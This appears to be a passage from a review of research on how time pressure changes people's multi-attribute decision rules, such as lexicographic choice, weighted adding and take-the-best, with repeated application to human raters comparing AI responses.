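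The accuracy score can also be low for a sensible shortcut. In one set, the most likely outcome had a probability of .86, and for that outcome the four gambles paid $7.76, $7.78, $7.06 and $7.88. A lexicographic chooser takes the last gamble because it pays 10 cents more than the next best. But that gamble pays little on the other outcomes, so its expected value is $6.93, compared with $7.67 for the first. A random pick is worth $7.06 on average, so the shortcut scores about −.2 on this problem. A person using the softer version of the rule, who treats a difference of 12 cents as a tie, would have compared the next outcome and chosen the first gamble.

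### When delay costs money

Under a deadline, a person can use all the time allowed without penalty. In *When Time Is Money*, Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996) studied a different kind of time pressure, in which the payoff shrinks the longer a person takes to decide. Someone buying a house in a rising market faces this pressure, as does a rater paid a fixed fee per comparison, whose hourly pay falls with every extra minute.

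When delay reduces the payoff, a slower rule leaves less of it, even if the person finishes. With two options, the trained people in the timing experiment took 33.0 seconds for a weighted sum and 17.7 for a lexicographic choice. If each second took away 1% of the payoff, they would keep 67% with the weighted sum and about 82% with the lexicographic choice. To break even, they would have to find an option about 23% better with the weighted sum, and options often differ by less than that.

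In the simulation for *When time is money*, the lexicographic rule was also a very attractive choice when delay was costly. In the two experiments that followed, participants generally adapted to the cost of delay, but they could fail to do so when a problem gave them conflicting reasons. In particular, when delay was costly, people whose goal was accuracy earned a lower expected payoff than people whose goal was to save effort. The extra time they took apparently cost them more than they gained from choosing better.

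That result holds only if the payoff includes the cost of time. For someone who buys ratings, the best choice is still the more accurate response, however long the rater takes. So a rater who adapts perfectly to her own pay could still give worse ratings.

### Following the eyes

Later researchers used eye trackers, cameras that record where a person is looking. The basic unit of the data is the fixation, a brief pause of the gaze on one spot.

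In *The ticking time bomb* (2016), Franco-Watkins, Davis and Johnson kept the hidden boxes but let people open them by looking at them. The 129 students guessed which of three movies had earned the most at the box office. The screen showed a plus or a minus for each movie on four cues: star power, a big budget, a PG-13 rating and an original screenplay. The students knew how reliable each cue was, from .80 for star power down to .50 for the screenplay. In each test problem, the weighted sum pointed to one movie and the lexicographic rule to another. For example, if only movie A has star power and it has nothing else, the lexicographic rule picks it because star power is the most reliable cue, but movie C, with a big budget and an original screenplay, has the higher weighted sum, 1.2 against .8.

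Each student worked under six time limits, from 18 seconds down to 3, and also had a block with no limit. This allows a much closer look at the supposed order of responses than comparing two separate groups does. Half of the students started at 18 seconds and moved to shorter limits, and the other half started at 3 seconds and moved to longer ones. With less time, students looked at far fewer cells, and at the shortest limits fewer of their choices fit the weighted sum. Fixation times changed only slightly. This is not what one would expect if people always speed up first, but a plus or a minus takes so little time to read that students may have had no room to speed up.

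Reading order did not follow the time limit either. Franco-Watkins and colleagues found mostly option-wise reading, which they partly attributed to the habit of reading from left to right, since each movie had its own row. Reading became more option-wise as the experiment went on, both for students whose limit loosened and for those whose limit tightened. Practice explains this more simply than time pressure does. Payne and colleagues had avoided confusing the two effects by presenting hurried and unhurried problems in random order.

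The order of the time limits also affected which rule some people used. Among students who began with a 3-second limit, 55% of those with better working memory chose mostly by weighted adding, compared with 24% of those with poorer working memory. Among students who began with 18 seconds, the figures were 33% and 41%, a much smaller difference. Students with poorer working memory seem to have been slower to adopt weighted adding when their first choices were rushed. Only 3% to 12% of each group consistently used the lexicographic rule.

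How people read was only loosely related to how they chose. Correlations between the index and choosing by the weighted sum ranged from .19 to .51, so reading order explained at most about a quarter of the differences between people.

Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure effects on decision-making in intertemporal loss scenarios*, kept every value visible. They recruited 72 people and analyzed data from 69. Participants chose between a smaller loss soon and a larger loss later, so each problem had only four values. They made the choices once without a time limit and once with a 3-second limit. Under the limit, average fixation time fell from 201 to 180 milliseconds, an acceleration of about 10%.

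The change in reading order was much clearer here. Zhou and colleagues used a different index, which also compares option-wise and attribute-wise moves but takes account of how many moves a person makes. With two options and two attributes it comes to

search measure = √2 × (option-wise moves − attribute-wise moves) / √(all moves)

The score fell from 0.29 without a time limit to −1.76 with one. Over ten moves, a score of −1.76 means roughly seven attribute-wise moves and three option-wise ones. For the same mix of moves, fewer moves give a score closer to zero, so the shorter search under pressure can't explain the more negative score.

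The effect on people's choices is less clear. The share who chose the larger, later loss fell from 56% to 51%. In a further analysis, shorter fixations and more attribute-wise reading had opposite effects on that choice, which nearly cancelled out. People who compare the two amounts and then the two delays could still be weighing the differences against each other, which would be a compensatory rule.

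People in this study hurried more than they needed to. They took 2.9 seconds on average without a time limit and 1.5 seconds with a 3-second limit. If that is typical, people feel more rushed than the length of a time limit suggests, and a rater with a two-minute target might finish in one minute.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, gave people one second to make each choice. The analysis of their first experiment covered 26 students, who chose between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value. The researchers described the sure amount as either a gain or a loss. Someone who started with 60 yuan might read "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan", both of which would leave her with 15 yuan.

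Without a time limit, the students looked more often at the gamble than at the sure amount (5.70 fixations against 4.11). With a one-second limit, they looked more often at the sure amount (2.73 against 2.28), and their choices followed the wording much more closely. The share choosing the gamble fell from 36% to 11% when the sure amount was described as a gain, and rose from 49% to 85% when it was described as a loss.

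The looking times for the two options add up to about 1.1 seconds per hurried choice, which is longer than the time limit and well above the average response time of about 0.67 seconds, so some of these figures must be wrong or include time outside the choice. In the second experiment, with 24 students and options that appeared half a second apart, time pressure did not strengthen the effect of the wording overall, and its influence depended on which option appeared first. Gong and colleagues counted looks per option without measuring reading order, so their results show a shift of attention but can't identify which decision rule people used.

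### Do hidden boxes change how people decide?

The Mouselab method may itself push people towards slow, one-at-a-time search, and a deadline would then make simple rules look more popular than they are. Normally a person can glance back and forth between values and may take in several at once. With hidden boxes, she has to decide to open each one and then remember what was in it. Franco-Watkins and colleagues also used hidden cells, which required people to remember earlier values while collecting new ones. Partly for that reason, they expected a switch to simpler rules under strict time limits. The students in Payne's first experiment opened boxes 35 times per unhurried choice when there were only 20 boxes, which suggests that they often had to go back to values they had forgotten.

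Payne and colleagues reply that, by their calculation, a person can move the mouse between boxes in under a tenth of a second, so most of the time goes to deciding where to point. This addresses the worry about slow hands but not the one about memory. Deciding where to point is also an extra step that an open display may not require.

The values were hidden in boxes for both the hurried and the unhurried choices, so hiding alone can't account for a difference between them. It could still make the difference larger, if remembering values is harder in a hurry. In eye-tracking studies, Zhou and colleagues found a marked shift to attribute-wise reading with nothing hidden, while Franco-Watkins and colleagues, who hid the values, found mostly option-wise reading. Hiding the values is therefore neither necessary for the shift nor enough to produce it, but the two tasks differed in too many other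 ways to show how large its effect is. Researchers can also show all the values at once and infer the rule from the choices alone, but then they can't see what people read.

Mouselab's hidden boxes may be less artificial than they seem for raters of AI responses, because a rater must remember response A while she reads response B. But Mouselab hides every attribute equally well, whereas some attributes of a text are easier to see than others.

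## Experiments that infer the rule from hurried choices

Researchers who infer decision rules from people's choices disagree about how time pressure affects those rules. Some have concluded that hurried people fall back on a single attribute, and others that most people can weigh several attributes in under two seconds.

### How researchers tell one rule from another

In the earlier example, a rater would pick AI response A whether she weighed everything or went by accuracy alone, so her choice doesn't show which rule she used. Experimenters need conflict problems, in which the rules lead to different choices. The invented problem below follows the style of a job-candidate task that recurs in this research.

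| Attribute | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Work ethic | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Creativity | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The lexicographic rule, which most of these researchers call take-the-best, picks A because A is more intelligent. Weighted adding picks B because the weighted totals are 31 for A and 34 for B. In *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) count a person as a weighted adder if she chooses the option with the higher weighted total on more than half of such problems, and otherwise as a take-the-best user.

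This method is crude. It puts even someone who flips a coin into one of the two groups. A choice of B is also better evidence against the lexicographic rule than for weighted adding, because other rules pick B too. Equal weighting favors B by 17 to 14, tallying favors it by two attributes to one, and a weighted sum that ignores creativity favors it by 29 to 27.

Different rules also often predict the same choices. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had people choose between two stocks using advice from four experts. Each rule they tested matched more than 80% of the choices, even though one rule weighs all the experts' advice and another uses only one expert's.

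People sometimes pick an option that their rule rejects. Researchers therefore add an error rate e, the chance of such a slip, and find the value that makes a person's choices most probable. Suppose a person chooses the option the lexicographic rule favors on eight of ten conflict problems, so that neither rule fits all her choices. If she uses the lexicographic rule, the probability of her exact series of choices is (1 − e)⁸ × e², which peaks at about .0067 when e = .2. If she is a weighted adder, eight of her ten choices were errors, and even with e at its sensible maximum of .5 the probability is only .5¹⁰, or about .001. The lexicographic rule makes her choices about seven times as probable. The error rate itself also matters, because a rule that needs an error rate of .45 predicts choices barely better than chance, even if it fits better than every other rule considered.

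A model with more adjustable numbers will fit almost anything better, so researchers usually charge for each one. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted values, n the number of choices and L the probability of the choices under the model. Lower scores are better. With 150 choices, each extra fitted value adds a penalty of about 5 points.

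Response times offer a second, fairly independent check on the classification, which uses only the choices. A person who uses the lexicographic rule should slow down when the candidates tie on the most important attribute, because she then has to compare them on the next one. Someone who adds up weighted attributes should slow down when the totals are close.

### Evidence that hurried people simplify

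*Inferences under time pressure* (Rieskamp and Hoffrage, 2008) provides the most direct support for a change of rule. In three studies, people looked up information on a computerized board and drew an inference from it. Some faced a time limit on each choice, and others were worse off if they were slow. Under severe pressure of either kind, the lexicographic rule predicted people's inferences best, whereas under mild pressure a weighted sum of all the information did. The result is hard to attribute to deadlines alone because both kinds of pressure produced it.

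However, people had to look up the values before they could use them. If someone had time to look up only one attribute, a weighted sum over that attribute and the lexicographic rule would always lead to the same choice. Part of the apparent change of rule may therefore only reflect people looking up fewer values.

*Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting* (Oh, Beck and colleagues, 2016) examines much shorter times. People learned to classify items from several cues, each correct only some of the time. With little time pressure, they weighted all the cues correctly and did nearly as well as possible. With limits below one second, they dropped the least informative cue or cues and kept using the rest.

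In *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), participants saw two shapes and had to pick the one that was a "treasure". The shapes varied in color, shape, contour and line orientation. After 240 practice trials with feedback, people made their choices within 2 seconds, 750 milliseconds or 500 milliseconds. The paper lists 48 people for each limit. Pilot participants had needed about 700 milliseconds on average. Chen and colleagues then compared how well the 15 possible combinations of features explained the choices. The most probable combination had all four features at 2 seconds, three at 750 milliseconds and two at 500.

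Of the models tested for how people might decide how many features to use, the one closest to the human data adds up the evidence from the features, strongest first, and discounts the total for each extra feature, more steeply when time is shorter. In this model, the person stops at the number of features with the highest discounted total.

Chen and colleagues' study is at most a weak replication of the 2016 result, because it reused the task and procedure from Oh and colleagues, four researchers worked on both papers, and the data may overlap. Neither study shows that people changed rules. People who drop the weakest cue and keep weighing the others are only filtering. Filtering is indistinguishable from the lexicographic rule only when a single cue is left, and even at half a second most choices were best explained by two cues.

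### Weighted choices in a second and a half

Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch reported the main counterexample in 2008. As Atun and colleagues recount it, people who saw all the information at once mostly made the choices that a weighted sum predicts, and needed only about 1.5 seconds. That is too fast to calculate a weighted sum step by step, so if people are weighing the values, they must be doing it some other way.

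Glöckner and Betsch propose parallel constraint satisfaction, in which a small network settles on the choice that best fits the evidence as a whole. In the stock problem, where the experts have been right 80, 70, 65 and 55 times in 100, the network has a node for each expert and each stock. An expert's node has a positive link to a stock she recommends and a negative link to one she warns against, and it receives input according to her track record. Activation flows along all the links at once, in both directions, over many cycles, so a stock that gains activation also strengthens the nodes of the experts who favor it. When the network stops changing, the stock with more activation is chosen. The number of cycles predicts how long the person takes to choose, and the final gap in activation between the stocks predicts how confident she feels.

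If people add up values one step at a time, more information should take longer to process. In the network, however, an extra expert who agrees with the others can help it settle sooner. Glöckner and Betsch found in 2012 that adding an attribute can shorten response times if it makes the information more coherent.

The network can also produce choices that look like weighted adding in one person and like take-the-best in another. The input from each expert is her accuracy minus .5, the accuracy of guessing, raised to a power P that can differ between people. If P is 1, the inputs are .30, .20, .15 and .05, and the three weaker experts together outweigh the best one. If P is 1.9, the best expert contributes about .10 and the other three together about .08. An apparent switch of rule could therefore be a change in P.

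Forst and Glöckner tested whether deciding quickly changes how people decide. They gave 128 people the same 60 stock problems, telling 67 of them to decide intuitively and as fast as possible and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. The quick group took 5.6 seconds per problem on average, and the reflective group took 9.2. The reflective group chose the best answer slightly more often, in 91% of choices compared with 87%.

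The researchers classified each person using their choices, response times and confidence together. The network model fitted best for 59% of people and weighted adding for 28%. The lexicographic rule or equal weighting fitted best for about 13% of each group, so people told to hurry were no more likely to use simple rules than people told to reflect. People also decided faster when the experts agreed, even though the number of ratings to read was always the same. A step-by-step sum can't easily explain this difference in speed.

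But nobody in this study faced a deadline. Five or six seconds is a long time to look at eight plus and minus signs, and people who feel hurried may behave differently from people who were only asked to be spontaneous.

Plus and minus signs are also easy to combine. In 2018, Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher used numbers instead. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting*, people chose between two fictional job candidates with scores on three to five attributes. They knew the weight of each attribute and had little time to answer. Based on their choices, 59% counted as weighted adders and 29% as take-the-best users. Most of the rest ignored the weights. According to Atun and colleagues, people picked the better candidate about 85% of the time and took less than two seconds on average.

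The weighted adders were more accurate than the take-the-best users and no slower. This fits poorly with the effort-accuracy account, which predicts that a simpler rule should at least save time. Response times were also consistent with how participants had been classified, as weighted adders slowed down on close decisions and take-the-best users slowed down when the candidates tied on the most important attribute.

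### Could one random attribute pass for weighting?

Atun and colleagues worried that people could look like weighted adders while using only one attribute per decision. A person might draw that attribute at random, with a probability equal to its share of the weight, and pick the candidate who is better on it. In the invented problem, she would go by intelligence half the time, work ethic a third of the time and creativity a sixth of the time. Over many choices, the more important attributes would influence her decisions more often, just as they would if she were adding.

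In a simulation of this chooser on 8,100 random problems, the attribute weights estimated from her choices were indistinguishable from those for a weighted adder. But she picked the better candidate only 73% of the time with three attributes, 69% with four and 67% with five, well below what people achieve.

Her accuracy rises to 83%, 80% and 77% if she discards the drawn attribute and draws another whenever the candidates differ on it by less than 3 points. When Atun and colleagues ran the usual classification on her choices, it labeled her a weighted adder in 85% of cases with three attributes and 74% with five, so choices alone can evidently mislead researchers about the rule she used.

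Response times can still catch her. Atun and colleagues compare two problems like these, with the same weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| Attribute weight | Large gaps: A, B | Small gaps: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8, 2 | 6, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 8 | 4, 6 |
| 1 | 2, 6 | 2, 2 |
| Weighted average | 5.0, 4.7 | 4.7, 4.3 |

A is ahead by a third of a point in both problems, so someone who weights and adds all the attributes should need about the same time for each. Someone who draws one attribute at a time should be faster when the gaps are large, because any attribute she draws will show an obvious winner. When the gaps are small, she may have to draw again. If people use one attribute at a time, their response times should fall as the gaps grow.

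In the experiment, 54 people in Paris each made 450 choices between two job candidates: 150 with three attributes, 150 with four and 150 with five. The scores ran from 1 to 9, the weights stayed the same, and the time limits were 3, 4 and 5 seconds. After each choice, people rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

Participants picked the better candidate 84% of the time and typically responded in 1.5 seconds. Based on their choices on conflict problems, 69% counted as weighted adders with three attributes, 69% with four and 63% with five. People mostly kept the same label as the number of attributes changed, and the two groups took about equally long to respond.

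People's choices were less consistent than those percentages suggest. On conflict problems, people chose the option with the higher weighted total only 62% of the time with three attributes and 56% with five. Conflict problems tend to be close calls, so errors are more common on them, but a typical "weighted adder" still fell well short of following the weighted sum on every problem.

Among these people, weighted adding fitted the choices only slightly better than the improved one-attribute chooser. With three attributes, the BIC scores were 115.8 for weighted adding and 120.1 for the one-attribute chooser, a gap much smaller than the variation between people. Atun and colleagues therefore set aside those who were too accurate for any version of the one-attribute chooser to match. With three attributes, they set aside 16 of the 37 weighted adders and examined the response times of the other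 21. They did the same with four and five attributes.

If these people had used one attribute at a time, their response times should have correlated negatively with the spread of the gaps, at about −.18 in the simulation with three attributes. The actual correlations averaged .05, .01 and −.02. Response times did depend on how close the weighted totals were, but the spread of the gaps added nothing to the prediction for any of these people. Their confidence also fell when the gaps were more extreme, whereas it should have risen if they were deciding on one clear attribute.

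The take-the-best users were slower and less confident when the other attributes favored the option they rejected, even after the researchers controlled for the size of the gap on the most important attribute. So they had taken in more than the one attribute that decided their choice.

A second experiment, with 63 people in another country, again found no sign in the response times that people chose by a single attribute. They were faster than the first group, taking a little over a second per choice, and about as accurate. But only 51% counted as weighted adders with three attributes, and 40% with four. Only the first experiment therefore clearly supported the claim that most people weigh all the attributes even when hurried.

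Both experiments show that many people can weigh three to five numbers in a second or two. The Paris experiment can't show whether hurry changes their rule, because it had no condition without a time limit. The limits were also generous, and only about 1% of answers came too late.

### Less consistent, with or without a new rule

Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, compared the same people's choices between gambles with and without real time pressure. They considered whether the pressure changes how much risk people want, makes their choices less consistent, or moves them to a simpler rule.

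A change in preference is easy to confuse with an increase in random error. If people choose the riskier gamble 40% of the time when unhurried and 45% when hurried, they may have become bolder, or they may just be making more random errors, which pull any percentage towards 50. The same ambiguity would arise if hurried raters picked the longer response more often than before.

To separate the explanations, Olschewski and Rieskamp gave each gamble a utility, which is its average payoff plus β times the spread of its payoffs. A negative β means that the person dislikes risk. The chance that she picks gamble y over gamble x is then

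P(y) = Φ[(U(y) − U(x)) / θ]

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The larger θ is, the less consistently she picks the gamble that she values more. Applied to the earlier pair of AI responses, where A leads by 0.45, the formula gives A an 82% chance if θ is 0.5 and a 67% chance if θ is 1. The rater's weights and rule are the same in both cases. She has only become less reliable, and B gains.

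In the first experiment, 43 students chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds per choice and once with 2. The 2-second limit was harsh, since people in a pretest took 1.8 seconds just to say which of two certain amounts was larger. In the second experiment, 60 students chose between gambles with up to four outcomes. Each student's time limit, 4.1 seconds on average, was based on their own faster practice choices.

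Hurried students picked the riskier gamble slightly more often, 40% of the time against 36% without time pressure in the first experiment, and 38% against 34% in the second. In the model, this increase came from less consistent choices. θ rose from .15 to .32 in the first experiment and from .26 to .36 in the second, while β did not change. Two other ways of modeling errors led to the same conclusion.

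The second experiment also contained pairs in which one gamble was better whatever the person's taste for risk, so that taste can't explain choosing the worse one. When the riskier gamble was worse, students took it 3% of the time without time pressure and 10% with it. When the safer gamble was worse, they took it 17% of the time without pressure and 22% with it.

The share of people who fitted a simple rule also rose, from 4% to 23% in the first experiment and from 21% to 38% in the second. Olschewski and Rieskamp call this increase slight, but 17 to 19 percentage points is more than slight. Only the first increase was statistically significant, though the second narrowly missed. The two estimates are similar enough to look like the same moderate effect. The best-fitting simple rule compared the lowest payoffs first, which resembles Ben Zur and Breznitz's finding that hurried people look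 at what they could lose.

Choices still became less consistent under time pressure when the model allowed for people switching rules, so switching can't be the whole explanation. But some of this inconsistency may reflect strategies the model couldn't represent. It included only three simple rules, all of which compare single payoffs in a fixed order, and it assumed that each person kept to one rule throughout a condition. Someone who skipped one of the four payoffs, or who used elimination by aspects on the harder problems, would probably be classified as weighing the payoffs but making errors.

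### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how participants got their information. Atun and colleagues suspect that Mouselab's hidden boxes caused the switch to simpler rules in Payne's experiments. Rieskamp and Hoffrage's participants also had to look things up. When everything is in view, as in the candidate experiments, forming a weighted impression takes little effort. But this doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Olschewski and Rieskamp also showed everything at once and some people still moved to simpler rules.

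How much pressure a time limit creates also depends on how long the task takes. Two seconds counted as no pressure in the treasure task but as severe pressure for the gambles. People seem able to weigh a few visible cues in one to two seconds, but they start dropping cues when they have much less time. The quick group in Forst and Glöckner's study was far from being that short of time.

Within the Paris sample, going from three attributes to five lowered the share of choices that followed the weighted sum on conflict problems, as expected, but only by six percentage points. These experiments also used pairs, whereas Payne's students chose among four gambles, and in the simulation larger sets hurt weighted adding most.

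Whether people know the weights may matter more. In 2007, Bergert and Nosofsky had people learn from feedback which features signaled that an insect was poisonous, and most ended up relying on a single feature. Atun and colleagues point out that in this training the best single feature and the weighted sum always gave the same answer, so people had no reason to learn the other features. Their own participants saw the weights on every trial. But people in the treasure task also learned from feedback, and they used all four features with 2 seconds, so learning the weights isn't enough on its own to make people rely on one cue.

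The labels depend on which rules the researchers included. Chen and colleagues would classify a person who drops the weakest cue and weighs the others as a filterer. In the candidate experiments, she would usually count as a weighted adder. In the invented problem, for example, ignoring creativity changes nothing. Some of the evidence for dropped cues and some of the evidence for fast weighting may therefore describe the same behavior. Group percentages also hide individual differences. Even in the samples where weighting was most common, about a third of people did something simpler.

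Atun and colleagues expect more people to use simple rules when the evidence takes more effort to find, as it does when a rater has to judge accuracy from a text. However, none of their experiments varied that effort.

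## Experiments on attributes that take longer to read

In the experiments described so far, the attributes were mostly numbers or symbols that were equally quick to read. These experiments therefore can't show whether a hurried person keeps using the most important attribute or the one that is easiest to read, and in a long text the two may differ.

A few experiments come close to varying an attribute's reading time, which is the time people need to learn an option's value on it. Some show the same information in an easier or harder layout, and others use attributes that people take in at different speeds. They concern countries, money, snacks and supermarket brands rather than AI responses.

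### The same cues in two layouts

Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, doubted the common claim that take-the-best is fast because it uses so little information. People using take-the-best have to find the most important cue and ignore the rest, which takes attention. Tallying uses every cue, but with the right display they may see which option more cues favor without counting.

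For their first experiment they recruited 206 people online and told 107 of them to tally and 99 to use take-the-best. Each problem showed seven invented economic statistics for two developing countries, and participants had to pick the country whose economy would produce more the following year. A checkmark meant a country was better on a statistic, a red cross meant it was worse, and an equals sign meant the two tied. The order of the statistics on the screen changed from one problem to the next.

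Participants practised on 72 problems with feedback and a list ranking the statistics by importance. They then did the same problems twice more without the list or feedback, once at their own pace and once with 2 seconds per problem. The two rules gave different answers on every problem, so each choice showed whether a participant had followed the assigned rule, and random clicking would match that rule 50% of the time.

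With a 2-second deadline, people using take-the-best followed their rule much less often than they had at their own pace, while people who tallied did about as well as before. This difference in the deadline's effect was statistically significant (F(1,177) = 329.37, p < .001). Take-the-best was also the slower rule. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love excluded people who made too many mistakes late in practice or missed too many deadlines, which removed 26 of the 99 take-the-best users but only one of the 107 who tallied. Including them did not change the conclusions.

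To see how far hurried people got with take-the-best, the researchers compared their choices with three shortened versions of the rule, which stop after one, two or three cues and then guess. Without a deadline, most people fitted the three-cue version, and three cues were enough for every problem. Under the deadline, only the one-cue version matched people's choices significantly better than chance (t(72) = 2.81, p = .006, against p = .097 for two cues and .229 for three). Someone who always found the top cue and guessed when it tied would have matched the rule on two thirds of the problems, because the top cue decided one third of them and guesses would match on half of the rest. The actual match was only about a third of a standard deviation above chance, so many people probably didn't find even the top cue in time.

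The second experiment split 194 new participants evenly between the rules. The statistics now always appeared in order of importance, and words such as "better" and "worse" replaced the colored marks. The deadline and the exclusion rules stayed the same, and 173 people remained after exclusions. This time tallying was the slower rule, and the deadline impaired it more (F(1,171) = 135.95, p < .001). People using take-the-best got through as many cues under the deadline as at their own pace (p = .84). Oddly, they followed the rule better on problems that required reading further down the list, but they also took longer on those, so they may have gained accuracy by slowing down.

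A rule's speed therefore depends on the layout as well as on how much information it uses. It is less clear which part of the layout mattered, because the second experiment changed the order and the colors at once. The fixed order also meant that people didn't have to remember the ranking, so some of the difficulty that seemed to come from searching in the first experiment may have come from remembering. Participants also couldn't choose their rule, so the experiments show which rules people can carry out in 2 seconds but not which ones they would choose.

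For a rater who wants to decide by accuracy, a pair of AI responses is more like the first display than the second. The claims that need checking could be anywhere in the text, and nothing marks them as right or wrong. The text is also arranged by response, while a rater who compares accuracy alone has to search by attribute. According to *A new task format for investigating information search and organization*, Bettman and Kakkar found that people tended to search brand by brand when information was arranged by brand, and attribute by attribute when the same information was arranged by attribute.

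### When one attribute gets a head start

A person who eventually considers every attribute may still be influenced more by the one she considers first. In *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define attribute latency as the time between when a person starts to process one attribute and when she starts to process the other. They are a different team from the one that ran the treasure task. They had 126 students choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as 40 in 7 days or 60 in 30 days. Each student made 200 choices with no time limit, 50 with a 2-second limit and 50 after a forced wait of 10 seconds. One choice, picked at random, was paid out.

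The researchers recorded the cursor's position about 70 times a second as it moved towards an option, and worked out when the difference in amount and the difference in delay each began to affect its path. Without a time limit, the amount affected the path first for 99 students and the delay did for 26. Students for whom the amount came first also chose the larger, later reward much more often.

On average, students made the patient choice 58.9% of the time with no limit, 65.5% under the deadline and 53.9% after the forced wait. But the deadline made students who looked at the amount first more patient and those who looked at the delay first less patient. Random errors can't easily explain this, because they would have pulled everyone's choices towards 50%. A simpler explanation is that the first attribute decided the choice before the second had much influence, and that the 10-second wait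 gave the second more time to affect the choice.

The amount's average head start also grew under the deadline, from 25% to 37% of the longest response time in the condition. It may not have grown in seconds, because the longest response was shorter under the deadline. Students may instead have leaned towards the larger reward before reading anything, which would look similar in the data. A model with a head start for one attribute did not predict new choices significantly better than a model without one.

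Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore ran four more studies with no deadline, in which they controlled the order by showing one attribute alone for a short time and then adding the other.

| Study | Students | Head start (seconds) | Patient choices, both shown together | Amount shown first | Delay shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 3 | 57.8% | 63.0% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 43 | 1.5 | 52.8% | 57.0% | 48.1% |
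| 4 | 69 | 3 | 59.3% | 66.6% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 66 | 1.5 | 59.2% | 63.9% | 54.8% |

The order in which the attributes appeared shifted choices by 9 to 12 percentage points in every study. In Study 4, students could answer before the second attribute appeared, and in 45.3% of the trials that showed the amount first, they chose without seeing the delay. The effect was only slightly smaller in Studies 3 and 5, where nobody could answer early. An earlier experiment by Fisher found no significant effect of order, possibly because it also varied how long people saw each attribute, which had a stronger influence.

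These results don't show that differences in reading time cause the head start, because an amount and a number of days are about equally quick to read. Two other findings come closer to showing this. *Minding One's Reach (To Eat)*, a review of mouse-tracking research on eating, describes a study in which the tastiness of foods began to affect the cursor's path about 195 milliseconds before their healthiness did. A second team found the same order, but the gap shrank when calorie information appeared next to the foods. *Adapt/Exchange Decisions Depend on Structural and Surface Features* reports that, even without a deadline, people are more willing to wait for a larger reward when the delay appears as a calendar date instead of a number of days. The date contains the same information, but a person has to work out how long the wait is and seems to give it less weight as a result.

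If people start with taste only because it is on their minds, a reminder about health might make them consider health first. Köster, Buabang and colleagues (2023), in *A value accumulation account of unhealthy food choices*, describe the evidence as mixed. A re-analysis of one experiment suggested that asking people to consider health made it affect their decisions sooner, but in another experiment people who had read about the importance of health still considered taste first. In their own two studies, having some participants rate foods for healthiness before each set of choices led to more healthy choices, even when time was short. A rater who has just scored a few responses for accuracy might also keep accuracy in mind. But checking a fact takes longer than seeing that a beetroot is healthier than a cookie, and a reminder does not shorten that time.

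### Pictures, small print and brand names

The study closest to the situation of a hurried reader is an eye-tracking experiment on shoppers, *Visual Attention During Brand Choice* (Pieters and Warlop, 1998). Shoppers under time pressure scanned faster, skipped some information and changed the order in which they looked. They skipped more of the ingredient text and less of the pictures. *Increased Preference and Value of Consumer Products by Attentional Selection* (Makarina, Hübner and Florack, 2019) cites the study as evidence that hurried consumers prefer information that takes less mental effort.

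Effort is a plausible explanation, but ingredient lists and pictures differ in other ways too, and shoppers may have skipped the ingredients because they cared little about them. But highly motivated shoppers skipped more of the pictures and less of the brand information. This favors the effort explanation, since it suggests that people did not rely on the pictures when they were trying hard to choose well.

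In a related experiment, Makarina and colleagues found that a deadline had little effect. Students first searched pairs of snacks for a sweet or a savory one, then chose between two snacks that an earlier group had liked about equally. One had been the target of a search and the other had been the snack to ignore. Without a time limit, students picked the former target 55.2% of the time. The researchers expected a deadline to strengthen this preference because it seemed automatic, but with 700 milliseconds per choice the figure was 56.4%, not a significant difference. Because the two snacks were about equally attractive, students never had to give up something important for something easy, which is the case that matters most for raters.

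Brightness is a purer surface feature because it carries no information about the food. Dai, Cone and Moher (2020), in *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences*, had 50 people choose between a healthy and an unhealthy food that they had rated one point apart on taste. People chose the healthy food 53% of the time when its picture was brighter, 50% when neither picture stood out, and 47% when the unhealthy one was brighter. This effect is small next to that of taste, though Dai and colleagues call it powerful. People chose the healthy food 71% of the time when it was the tastier one and 29% when it wasn't. The effect of brightness persisted under time pressure in a second experiment. Dai and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Milosavljevic and colleagues, in which, when the pictures appeared only briefly, brightness predicted choices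 better than people's preferences did.

Nowlis (1995), in *The effect of time pressure on the choice between brands*, found that people under time pressure were more likely to choose higher-quality brands over lower-quality ones, and top models over basic ones. Ease of reading alone doesn't explain this, because a price is as quick to read as a brand name. Perhaps quality mattered more to these buyers when they were hurried, or perhaps they used the brand as a quick sign of quality. Nowlis did not vary how long the attributes took to read, so we can't tell which. Judging quality by brand works well as long as the better-known brands do make better products. A rater who takes neat formatting as a sign of careful work makes a similar assumption.

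### A worked example with accuracy at 30 steps

This example uses hypothetical numbers and the earlier pair of responses, in which A is better only on accuracy but has the higher weighted total. The earlier count treated every operation as one step. This example instead assumes that judging the accuracy of one response takes 30 steps, because the rater has to read it closely and look something up, while every other reading, multiplication, addition and comparison still takes one. At 1.2 seconds per step, about the time trained people needed to read one value, 30 steps take 36 seconds, which isn't long for checking facts.

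| Rule | Steps | Total | Done within 50 steps? | Choice if finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding, all attributes | 60 for accuracy, 6 other reads, 8 products, 6 sums, 1 comparison | 81 | No | A |
| Lexicographic, accuracy first | 60 for accuracy, 1 comparison | 61 | No | A |
| Weighted adding without accuracy | 6 reads, 6 products, 4 sums, 1 comparison | 17 | Yes | B |
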